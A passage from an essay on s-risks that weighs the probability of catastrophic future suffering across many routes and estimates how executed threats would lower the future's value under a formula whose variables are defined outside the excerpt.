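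They can also argue that catastrophic suffering could come about in many ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* mentions intentional harm, side effects of other large projects, and natural processes that nobody controls. The Center for Reducing Suffering says such suffering would be unprecedented only in scale, since the mechanisms behind it are already familiar. It also points out that even if each route is very unlikely, the chance of at least one occurring is much higher. Ten independent routes with a 2 percent chance each would give a combined chance of about 18 percent.

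Real routes are unlikely to be independent, because a wise and well-governed society would probably avoid most of them, while a reckless one might follow several. Threats are also only one of the routes, so this argument supports concern about suffering in general more than concern about extortion.

A good estimate of t would matter most to people whose k is between 4 and 10, and would change few minds at either extreme. For people in that range, under the original formula, executed threats that used 0.1 percent of resources would reduce the future's value by about one point or less, while threats that used 5 percent would reduce it by 25 to 55 points.
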